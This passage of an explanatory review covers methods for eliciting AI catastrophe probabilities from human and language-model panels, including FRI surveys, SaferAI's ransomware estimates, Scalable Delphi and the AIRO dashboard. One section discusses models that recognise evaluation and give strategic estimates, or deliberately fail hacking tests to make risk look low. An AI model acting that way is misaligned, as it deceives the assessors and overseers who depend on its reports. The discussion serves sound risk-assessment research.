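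Saeri and colleagues nevertheless argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many frameworks for managing risk. This argument relies heavily on a number they describe as uncalibrated. Regulators do have to act on something, though, and even if the panel overestimated the risk tenfold, a 2% chance of catastrophe would be alarming if it meant a million deaths, but not if it meant fraud losses that add up to $100 billion. Regulators cannot tell from the study which of these the experts meant.

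The ranking of the risks also needs care, because the five with the highest average severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, and different people rated each one. A risk could rank highly because the specialists who rated it are unusually worried people. Saeri and colleagues partly addressed this by asking all participants to choose their three greatest concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and power centralisation came second with 23.5%. Both were also among the five most severe risks, which is good evidence that AI risk specialists see them as priorities. By contrast, overreliance on AI ranked eighth among participants' concerns but twentieth by severity.

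### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

FRI used a much narrower definition of a global catastrophe: the death of more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. FRI asked for the probability that AI would cause such a catastrophe, first if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and then if it progresses rapidly. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

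| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The increase in risk is roughly fivefold for 2050 and 2100, as FRI describes it, but more than twelvefold for 2030.

An assessor who wants a single figure has to decide how likely each scenario is. An assessor who ignores intermediate scenarios and gives rapid progress a 20% chance would put the risk by 2030 at 0.26% (20% × 1% + 80% × 0.08%). With a 60% chance of rapid progress, the estimate would be 0.63%.

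*Introducing LEAP* also reported a figure of 23% for rapid progress. The survey had asked the same panel to predict what share of its members would say, in 2030, that the world most closely resembled the rapid scenario, and 23% was the average answer. This is not a probability of rapid progress, because an expert could give that answer while being certain that most of the panel would choose another scenario. FRI first reported the figure as a probability, but corrected its wording after readers objected.

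Medians also don't show how much the panel disagrees. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across many questions about AI, about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If a typical expert's distribution has a standard deviation of 10, the distribution for the whole panel then has a standard deviation of about 14. Relying on a single expert would therefore give too narrow a range, even if she reported her uncertainty honestly.

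These estimates can support the claim that the median expert on this panel thinks rapid progress would make a global catastrophe several times more likely. They are much weaker evidence that the probability is 0.08% rather than, say, 0.5%. If no catastrophe happened by 2030, that would be consistent with either number, and experts have had little practice at telling such small probabilities apart.

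FRI's question about cybercrime is easier to check. The median expert expects losses reported to the FBI in 2026 to total $25 billion if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. Nobody will know which forecast applies until 2030, but a figure of $45 billion for 2026 would be well above both medians.

### How much of the gap comes from the definition

The MIT panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by late 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone. The median expert on FRI's panel gave between a 0.08% and 1% chance of any AI-caused catastrophe by 2030. The MIT panel's estimate is roughly 20 to 270 times as high.

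Another question in FRI's survey allows a rough test of how much the definition matters. FRI also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by 2050. Supposing that it does happen, experts put the chance of its happening by 2031 at one in four. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031. (FRI's summary could also be read as giving 25% outright, which would make the definition matter even more.)

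| Event | Panel | Probability by about 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years | FRI | 0.08% to 1% |
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | FRI | About 16% |
| Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, $100 billion of losses or a comparable intangible harm | MIT and Queensland | 21.5% |

The easier definition raised the same panel's estimate, in the same survey, by a factor of 15 to 190. A difference in definition could therefore explain most of the gap between the two studies.

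This probably does not explain the whole difference between the two estimates. The MIT study's 21.5% is the higher estimate, even though it covers only one of 24 risks and required 1 million deaths, compared with 50 in FRI's easier question. If the MIT experts were mainly thinking of financial losses, the two questions are similar and the remaining difference is small. If they were mainly thinking of deaths, they were far more pessimistic than FRI's panel. They may also have been thinking of harms that FRI's question left out, such as authoritarian lock-in. The survey did not ask which kind of harm they had in mind, so nobody can divide the remaining difference precisely among these explanations.

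### How much may come from the panel and the method

Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Their participants also rated the areas they work on, where concern may be greatest. They add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Forecasting tournaments that used the same 800-million-death definition produced estimates from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't explain the 35-fold range.

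A panel's estimate can depend heavily on who is chosen for it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 participants. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. A panel with three concerned members for every sceptic would have a mean of about 15%, and one with the opposite ratio would have a mean of about 5%. The project chose its participants because they disagreed about AI, so its results do not show how common either view is. But they do show that an organiser could get almost any answer between 0.12% and 20% through recruitment alone.

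The two studies' estimates also differ because Saeri and colleagues reported means and FRI reported medians. For rare disasters the mean is often several times the median, so comparing one panel's mean with the other's median exaggerates how much their members disagree.

The answer format may have had an effect too. An expert with no firm view who spreads 100 points evenly over five levels of harm gives catastrophe 20%, close to the highest figures in the MIT study. An expert who thinks the chance is 0.08% has to enter a fraction of a point, which few people will bother to do. FRI's direct question about one event made it easier to give a very small number. A new study could measure the effect of the format by asking half of its panel to spread points over the five levels and the other half only for the probability of the worst outcome.

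Saeri and colleagues defend their estimates by noting that they are within about an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. For an estimate of 20%, the platform forecast could then be anything from about 2% upwards. The comparison is a fair check against gross error, but it would not help a regulator whose decision depends on whether the risk is 3% or 20%.

### What performance weights could add

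Performance weights would have been difficult to use in the MIT study. Its participants rated 24 subjects as different as privacy and weapons, and each would have needed its own seed questions. FRI could use performance weights more easily, because some of its panel's short-run forecasts about AI have already resolved. It could compare the catastrophe estimates of its more and less accurate experts, as it did after its earlier tournament. If the more accurate experts expected faster progress, weighting them more heavily would move the combined forecast towards the rapid scenario, but it would not test their judgment that a catastrophe has a 1% chance in that scenario.

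SaferAI's panel is the best suited to Cooke's method. It was small, it estimated quantities within a single field, and each expert gave ranges that an analyst could convert into quantiles. Each expert made 50 estimates in the first round, so ten seed questions on cyberattacks would have added about a fifth to the number. The team could then have checked whether the expert who gave estimates below the baseline was careless or unusually well informed, and whether the people who predicted the greatest damage were accurate enough to justify their influence on the mean.

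## Using language models as panel members

SaferAI found that human experts on AI risk are hard to recruit, and questioning them is slow. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months and that its experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. By the time the study ends, new AI models may have made the questions out of date, and there is rarely money to bring the panel back. Lorenz and Fritz tried using language models in place of the experts. Imitating SaferAI's ransomware panel with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 cost $11 and took 11 minutes.

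### How Scalable Delphi works

The analyst first writes a persona for each simulated expert. For cyberattacks, Lorenz and Fritz used five: an intrusion detection specialist, a malware reverse engineer, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence officer who tracks attackers, and a compliance officer. One language model simulated all five, with different instructions for each.

The panel then works like any other Delphi panel. The simulated experts give private estimates with reasons, read an anonymous summary, and confirm or revise their answers. The language model also acts as mediator and writes the summary, without recommending a value. The analyst combines the final estimates, using the mean for most single values, the median for skewed ones, and an equally weighted mixture if the experts gave quantiles.

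The analyst can repeat the elicitation with new evidence or a reworded question. Unlike a human panel, the models can start each run with no memory of the last one, so earlier answers do not anchor later ones.

### Predicting hidden benchmark scores

Since nobody knows the answers to the target questions, Lorenz and Fritz looked for tests that any reliable estimator must pass. They took the published results of many AI systems on three hacking benchmarks: Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym (which has 1,507 software vulnerabilities). They hid one score at a time and asked the simulated experts to estimate it from the remaining scores and short descriptions of the systems.

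The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025, had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems' scores. Memory does not explain this result, because the two models missed by 18.9 and 13.4 points when Lorenz and Fritz asked them to recall Cybench scores without any other information.

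The correlation for BountyBench is less impressive than it looks because scores differ so much between types of task. The benchmark scores AI systems on finding, exploiting and fixing flaws, and the systems found at most 12.5% of the flaws but fixed between 25% and 90%. Guessing the average score for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79. Among scores for the same type of task, the panel's correlation was 0.71.

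Lorenz and Fritz then withheld the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks. The correlation within each type of task fell to 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Uninformed guessing tends to produce negative correlations because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores, so guesses near that average tend to be low when the truth is high. Telling the panel which AI systems it was judging restored most of the accuracy, but describing only the benchmark hardly helped.

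The panels' uncertainty estimates were much less accurate. Their ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated confidence intervals. An assessor worried about the worst 5% of outcomes therefore cannot rely on such ranges. She would have to ask the models for quantiles and score their answers to seed questions, as she would with human experts.

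These tests used a single round without a mediator, so they say nothing about whether the feedback in a simulated Delphi improves accuracy.

### From a benchmark score to a real attack

To estimate GPT-4o's score, for example, one simulated expert reasoned that the model is weaker than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which scored 60%, and stronger than o3-mini, which scored 22.5%, so it probably scored around 30%. This is a sensible way to fill in a missing result, and a panel that could not do it would be useless. Lorenz and Fritz therefore treat the test as a necessary condition, not as proof.

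No such table exists for real attacks. Nobody can give the panel the success rates of 19 similar criminal groups and ask for the twentieth. The success rate of an attack also depends on what the criminals want, how well the victim guards its network and how quickly it reacts, none of which affects a benchmark score. Hidden benchmark scores are therefore good seed questions for estimating which hacking tasks a new AI model can do, but poor ones for estimating how many more criminals will take up ransomware.

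Even for AI capabilities, the test is hardest in the cases where assessors most need estimates. On CyberGym, the panels' estimates were furthest off when the hidden system had outperformed every system they could see. An assessor judging a new frontier model is usually in that position.

### Agreement with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also reproduced three human studies using simulated panels of five. In SaferAI's earlier study, two human panels had estimated how likely criminals are to succeed in writing malware with the help of AI models of varying ability. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5.0 percentage points on average and Opus 4.1's by 12.8, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. GPT-5.1 was therefore closer to the first panel than the second panel was, but it must have differed from the second by at least 11.6 points on average. Because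 the human panels disagreed so much, GPT-5.1's agreement with one of them is only weak evidence that its estimates are accurate.

The simulated panels did worst on a puzzle called "Unbreakable". The human experts pointed out that its place in SaferAI's ranking, which is based on human solving times, overstated its technical difficulty. They put the chance of success at 30% to 39%, while the simulated panels put it at 51% to 61%. The models may have accepted a ranking that people with hands-on experience questioned.

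On SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the simulated panels stayed close to the human medians for probabilities but not for counts. These are the final medians for the most capable AI model in the study:

| | Baseline without AI | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives 12,000 attempts a year for the human panel, about 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1. The choice of language model would change the estimated damage about 19-fold, even if the two agreed on everything else. The written reasons do not help to decide between them, because both panels mention the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but attach very different numbers to them.

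The third study asked 22 scientists how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. For 2050 under high warming, both simulated panels gave lower estimates than the scientists, about 65 mm compared with 120 mm, even though the published study may have been in the models' training data. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

When Lorenz and Fritz gave GPT-5.1 a few years of newer measurements, its medians fell by 11% to 28%. For 2300 under high warming, the estimate dropped from 1,178 mm to 941 mm. This shows that an analyst can update a finished study with little effort, but not that the new figure is better. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the size of the change was right.

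### The ambiguous ransom question

One gap between the human and simulated panels in the ransomware study came from different readings of a question. In its worksheet, SaferAI stated that 30% of victims pay, with an average payment of $550,000, and then asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. The human experts gave the average among victims who pay. In each simulated panel, four of the five experts started from $165,000 (30% of $550,000), which is the average if victims who don't pay count as zero.

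Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning, then reworded the question to ask only about victims who pay. With the new wording, GPT-5.1's median was within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. Opus 4.1's median was close to the human median at the lowest level but rose to 1.7 times the human median at the highest.

The study treats the human experts' reading of the question as the intended one, but the wording supports the other reading at least as well. If the risk model multiplies by the payment rate elsewhere, the right number is $550,000, and $165,000 is too low by a factor of more than three. Otherwise, $165,000 is right. Human experts who all make the same assumption will not reveal this ambiguity. An analyst could therefore run a simulated panel to find ambiguous questions before taking up human experts' time.

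The episode also exposed two weaknesses. First, simulated panels can evidently conform just as human ones do. Only one of Opus 4.1's simulated experts had read the question as intended, and it estimated $575,000. After the mediator reported that the panel's mean was $254,000, that expert cut its estimate to $275,000 on the grounds that it was an outlier. Second, Opus 4.1's written reasons never mentioned the $165,000 that most of its answers started from. That figure appeared only in the longer reasoning the model produced before answering, so someone checking only the official record would have missed it.

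### SaferAI's simulated experts

Murray and colleagues used simulated experts because they had a human panel for only one of their nine scenarios, and they compared the two kinds of panel on that scenario. The simulated experts were close to the humans on probabilities but often gave much lower estimates for quantities, so they also predicted less total damage. The gap grew as the AI model in the question became more capable. The simulated experts were also less uncertain than the humans, especially at high levels of capability, where the gap was largest.

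A cybersecurity expert then checked all the simulated estimates for implausible values. This check may catch absurd numbers, but a reviewer has little reason to object to an estimate of 20 attackers when a human panel would have said 40.

Scaling up the quantities in the other eight scenarios would not reliably correct them, because the direction of the error, if it is an error, depends on the language model. On the same ransomware scenario, Lorenz and Fritz's Opus 4.1 panel gave higher counts than the humans. The two comparisons are not fully independent, because both use the same nine human experts and Fritz worked on both studies.

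### An automated risk dashboard

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts by AI models, in September 2026. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on a general index of capabilities, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Each model searches the web, reads sources, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The models repeat this weekly, and the dashboard reports the unweighted median of their forecasts.

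FRI had asked its human panel a similar question a few months earlier, about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least a tenth of humanity:

| | AI models, September 2026 | Human experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

For 2050, the four models' estimates ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two models must both have answered at least 4.5%, which makes Opus 5 the outlier.

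*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) cites a figure below 5% for 2050, presumably from a later week. The two figures don't show whether the models' answers changed because of new information or would have varied anyway. FRI could settle this by asking each model the same question several times in one day and publishing the spread.

The dashboard also forecasts smaller disasters, at thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage. Harford sees this as an advantage because people can observe smaller losses and may learn something from them about larger ones. As in the MIT study, though, either deaths or damage can meet the threshold, so the forecast does not give the probability of that many deaths. FRI cautions readers about this.

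FRI describes AIRO as a supplement to human judgment. Its main reason for trusting the models is that one of them matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, FRI's own test of forecasting skill. FRI says this result gives "some basis" for confidence. But Jackson and colleagues note that such tests have not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with FRI's staff, lists other kinds of questions on which AI forecasters' accuracy is unproven. About a year before the article, FRI tested models on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Nobody knows how well models forecast decades ahead. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

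A forecast of AI catastrophe by 2050 is long-term and depends on AI progress. Some of AIRO's forecasts are also conditional. The models' estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when conditioned on faster progress over the next six months than each model had predicted. SaferAI's questions are conditional too, because they specify the AI model's ability. Good results on ordinary forecasting questions therefore offer limited support for any of these estimates.

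### Five personas, one model

Averaging estimates from several personas does little to improve accuracy if they all make the same errors. If five simulated experts each typically miss by 10 percentage points and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, their average still misses by about 9.6. Personas based on the same language model rely on the same training data, so their errors are likely to be highly correlated.

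Lorenz and Fritz also found that personas had little effect on estimates. In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by only 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models was still 4.4. In the malware study, replacing the five specialists with five identical superforecasters changed the estimates by only two or three points. FRI's staff told Astral Codex Ten that an AI forecaster instructed to adopt the view that AI will progress fast just raises all its AI estimates, without working out what the view implies.

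Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the spread in the first round and the disagreement between models are better signs of uncertainty than the final spread of a single panel. An analyst should therefore use several language models, preferably from different developers. AIRO's four models come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and even models from different companies were trained on much of the same internet text.

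### When the estimator resembles the system

Jackson and colleagues raise a deeper concern, which they call epistemic circularity. The models estimating the risk have essentially the same design as the systems being assessed. Most of what a language model has learned about such systems comes from texts about weaker predecessors, so its estimate of how much its own generation could help an attacker may be too low, even without deception.

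A language model may also mislead the panel deliberately. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models may become better at recognising when someone is evaluating them, and could then give strategic estimates. A model that deliberately failed a hacking test could also tell a risk panel that such models are harmless. The benchmark and panel results would then agree, and the assessor would take this as confirmation of low risk. GPT-6 Astra gave the highest of AIRO's four estimates for 2050, which shows no sign of playing down the danger, but one forecast cannot rule out strategic estimates.

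Seed questions would detect a model's lack of knowledge more reliably than deliberate distortion, because a model could answer the seed questions accurately and distort only its answers to the target questions. A human expert could do the same, but a human panel usually includes people with different interests, whereas five personas run on one model share any bias that model has.

The analyst can at least keep the model under assessment, and others from the same developer, off the panel. This need not reduce accuracy much. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, two models that anyone can download, predicted the benchmark scores about as well as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 did, though the two downloadable models came out after the benchmarks, and their training data may have included some of the answers. Outsiders can also rerun a downloadable model, even after its developer has moved on to a newer one.

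### Whether officials would accept the result

Jackson and colleagues expect policymakers to be more sceptical of simulated experts than of human ones, even if the two are equally accurate. This is partly habit, but officials also have to justify their decisions. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a policymaker who acts on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, and that the explanation has to come from the forecaster. The essay is about forecasts of human extinction in general, but its argument applies with more force when the forecaster is a language model, because nobody can call a model before a committee.

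A simulated panel leaves an unusually full record, with every prompt, estimate and revision. But Opus 4.1's missing $165,000 shows that a model's stated reasons may omit the step that produced its estimate. An analyst who wants to defend such an estimate should therefore keep the longer reasoning as well.

Jackson and colleagues recommend validating more strictly, using several methods side by side, and combining automated estimates with human oversight. Validation is easier in one respect, because a language model can answer 200 seed questions as readily as 10. The answers must have appeared after the model's training ended, and the model must not be able to look them up.

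For panels that combine models and human experts, the evidence so far suggests having models estimate the probabilities of individual steps and human experts estimate counts, damage and anything on which different models disagree. SaferAI could test this division on its other eight scenarios by asking a human panel to estimate a random sample of, say, 20 parameters without seeing the simulated answers.

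## Judging whether an elicited probability is defensible

A panel, human or simulated, will produce a probability for almost any question, so an official who receives one has to decide how much weight it deserves. Cooke set out four principles that an elicitation should meet before anyone calls its result a rational consensus. He describes them in *Building on Foundations*:

- scrutability, which he there calls traceability: every step of the calculation is open and others can reproduce it
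- empirical control: the analyst checks the experts' answers against facts
- neutrality: the scoring rewards experts for stating what they believe
- fairness: the analyst does not judge the experts before scoring them.

Cooke considers empirical control the most important of the four principles, and links it to the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that scientific claims must be open to refutation. He calls the principles necessary but not sufficient, so a study can meet them all and still be wrong. Their main effect is to shift the burden of proof to any expert who later rejects the result. That expert has to show where the study broke a principle or how to improve on the principles.

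O'Hagan, who helped develop SHELF, asked whose probability a rational consensus represents, since perhaps nobody on the panel believes it. Cooke replied that it belongs to any rational person whose own probabilities agree with it. An official who is told "6%" therefore has to decide whether she has good enough reasons to adopt that probability as her own.

### Six checks for an auditor

The principles are too general to apply directly to a report that contains a number. An auditor can turn them into six checks:

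1. The question is resolvable. It passes the clarity test, and somebody will be able to find out the answer.
2. The seed questions come from the same field as the target question and call for the same kind of reasoning.
3. The analyst has tested the combined estimate, preferably on seeds that she did not use to set the weights.
4. Readers can see how far the experts disagreed, and why.
5. The decision would be the same under another reasonable pooling rule.
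6. The probability lies within the range that the seeds tested.

The third check is on the combined estimate, because people will use that number and it can be well calibrated even when most of the experts are not. The pooling rule needs its own check because the mean can be ten times the log-odds average when experts disagree widely about a small probability. Cooke wants every arbitrary choice, such as the background range or the cut-off for weights, to be adjustable in the software so that others can see how much it affects the result.

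Doing well on seed questions whose true values are shares between 5% and 80% does not show that an expert can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from a risk of 1 in 100,000. Testing that directly would take thousands of cases.

Neutrality and fairness concern how the analyst treated the experts, so the auditor has to look for them in the study's records. The auditor checks whether the analyst fixed the scoring rule and the grounds for excluding people before seeing any answers, and whether anyone on the panel stood to gain from a high or low result. Cooke thinks that experts who tried to game the scoring would be easy to spot, and reports suspecting only one expert, in one panel, of letting business interests shape the answers. This may happen more often on AI panels, where conflicts of interest are harder to avoid.

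An estimate that fails a check may still be correct. The official just has one less reason to rely on it.

### One step of a ransomware attack

In one step of a ransomware attack on a small firm, the attackers try to run their code on the firm's machines. SaferAI put the success rate of this step at 50% without AI. The target question is what the rate would be for criminals with unrestricted access to an AI model of a stated ability.

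Nobody counts failed attacks on real firms, so the true success rate of AI-assisted attacks may never be known. But professional testers could use the AI model to attack copies of a typical small firm's network and count their successes. A question about the result of such a trial can be resolved. Criminals may do better or worse than the testers, and the analyst should state separately how much she adjusts for this, so that others can dispute the adjustment.

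SaferAI's panel answered no seed questions, so its estimates fail the checks on seeds and on tested performance. A new panel could pass both, since unpublished trials and testers' reports offer seed questions close to the target. Murray and colleagues did report how much their experts disagreed, which was a moderate amount for probabilities.

When experts broadly agree and the probability is near the middle of the scale, the choice of pooling rule makes little difference to the result. Suppose nine experts answer 45%, 50%, 55%, 55%, 60%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 80%. The mean and the median are both 60%, and averaging the log-odds gives 60.6%. A rate of 60% is also well within the range that ordinary seed questions can test.

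### Human extinction from AI by 2100

The best-documented estimates of this risk come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The AI experts' median was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. A quarter of them gave 1% or more, and another quarter gave values too small to read off the published graph.

The question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is only partly resolvable. If extinction does happen, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Whether humans still exist in 2100 is a clear question, but whether AI was the cause is less clear, for example if a person used AI to design a virus.

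No known seed question requires the same reasoning, and in the tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy showed no clear link to their views on long-run risk. Nobody has tested a combined estimate of this kind. The probabilities are also at or below the lowest ones for which forecasters have a meaningful record.

The tournament's organisers reported disagreement well, publishing the spread of estimates and the forecasters' reasons in detail. The spread gives a rough idea of how much the pooling rule matters. Suppose the answers from a panel of six match the quartiles and median of each group: 12%, 3%, 1%, 0.38%, 0.25% and 0.001%, substituting the last figure for a value too small to read. The mean is 2.8%, the median 0.69% and the log-odds average 0.40%. The highest of these three results is seven times the lowest, and the gap would be wider if the smallest answer were smaller. Bates meets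 the same problem in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* when he combines uncertain steps into an estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. He warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

| Check | Ransomware step | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolvable question | Yes, if it names a trial | Partly |
| Seeds from the same field | Available, but SaferAI used none | None known |
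| Tested combined estimate | Possible, but not yet done | No |
| Reported disagreement | Yes | Yes |
| Robust to the pooling rule | Yes, if answers are as close as in the example | No |
| Within the tested range | Yes, once there are seeds | No |

Neutrality is doubtful too, because the tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. Someone who privately believed 5% but expected the others to say 0.4% had a reason to answer 0.4%.

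### The argument that governments should ignore extinction probabilities

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard such estimates. They reposted the essay in 2026 with "still" added to its title. They argue that a government owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, and that nobody can justify a particular probability of extinction from AI. They do not object to academics making these forecasts or to companies using them.

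In their view, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by counting similar cases, calculating from a trusted theory, or pointing to her track record.

Car insurers estimate risk by counting similar cases. Their estimates may vary by around 20% depending on which drivers they include, which is good enough for setting prices. Forecasters estimating the risk of extinction from AI have tried counting animal extinctions, past economic transformations and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

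Theory can make up for missing data, as it does for large asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI, where the main unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it.

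Even a forecaster with a theory has to allow for the possibility that the theory is wrong. Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly mistaken, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from a guess about the model's reliability.

A good track record also isn't enough to show that a forecaster's probability is defensible. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and scoring rules barely penalise people for overestimating rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier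 score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating rare events is undetectable.

That conclusion is too strong because it depends on the two forecasters answering different questions. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and luck on the other questions cancels out. Under either scoring rule, the number of forecasts needed then falls to roughly 100,000, of which only about 1,000 concern events that rare. Researchers could run that test in a large tournament, perhaps set in simulated worlds as Karger and colleagues suggest. It would show who is good at estimating small probabilities in general, but not who is right about AI.

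Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible, but they deliberately leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, on the grounds that the people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for a political debate, but it does not show whether the estimates are too high or too low. In the same tournament, both superforecasters and experts underestimated how fast AI would improve.

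The logarithmic score rewards people for reporting the mean of their range, as the essay concedes in a footnote. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%, her mean is about 1%, which is the right number for calculating an expected loss. So the essay is wrong to argue that the score encourages people to answer near the top of their range on the grounds that a near-zero answer is heavily penalized if the event happens.

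Narayanan and Kapoor's final worry is that experts express vague fears as precise-looking figures, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again. Lina Khan, while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

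### The case for stating the numbers anyway

The strongest reason to state a number is that words hide disagreement. Khan's 15% surprised people only because she gave a figure. If she had said she was optimistic, people with far lower estimates would have assumed she agreed with them.

People can also use numbers to find out where they disagree. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction at 10% and another at 0.1%, and each says what their estimate would be if an AI model escaped its developer's control and caused a blackout. If the first would stay at 10% and the second would rise to 5%, they mainly disagree about whether such an escape will happen, and they can look for evidence about that.

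Forecasters can also partly test the views behind their probabilities over time by observing whether smaller AI disasters occur. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 10% probability to the view that AI is on course to cause extinction. She thinks there is an 80% chance of an AI disaster with 1,000 deaths by 2035 if that view is right, and a 20% chance if it is wrong. If no such disaster happens, she should lower her 10% to about 2.7%. If one does, she should raise it to about 31%.

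This works only if she commits to those figures in advance. Someone who expects AI to cause no trouble until it suddenly takes over would give 20% in both cases, so nothing that happens by 2035 would change her mind. titotal also argues, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that deaths caused by today's AI are a poor guide to the future technology that people are worried about. A long run of small accidents, or none, is therefore weak evidence about extinction unless the forecaster has explained how the two are connected.

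A third argument is that officials cannot avoid acting on some probability. Suppose a government values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, so that extinction would cost $8,000 trillion even ignoring future generations. A safety rule that costs $80 billion is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. A government that uses these values and rejects the rule on grounds of cost is acting as if the reduction would be smaller than that, even if no one has stated a probability.

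But nobody can test a claim that a rule lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. With stakes this high, almost any rule that might help would seem justified. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. The example also shows that an official needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. As one reader commented beneath their essay, she can't learn that from a forecast of the total risk.

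Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible. Another reader asked whether such policies should also be adequate if the risk is high. The question is fair, because a government that adopts only measures that would be worthwhile at zero risk is treating the risk as zero. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself an untested judgment about probabilities.

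No current extinction estimate should be used in a cost-benefit calculation as if it were a measured rate. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has called 10% "not unreasonable", but Harford reports that he added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. The estimates are still worth publishing as a record of what people think, provided that readers see the whole spread and the reasons. An official can then ask whether a proposed policy would be worthwhile at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and look hardest at the policies for which the answer changes.

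### Belief and plausibility

A single probability does not show how much evidence it is based on. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) suggests using two numbers from Dempster–Shafer theory that do show this.

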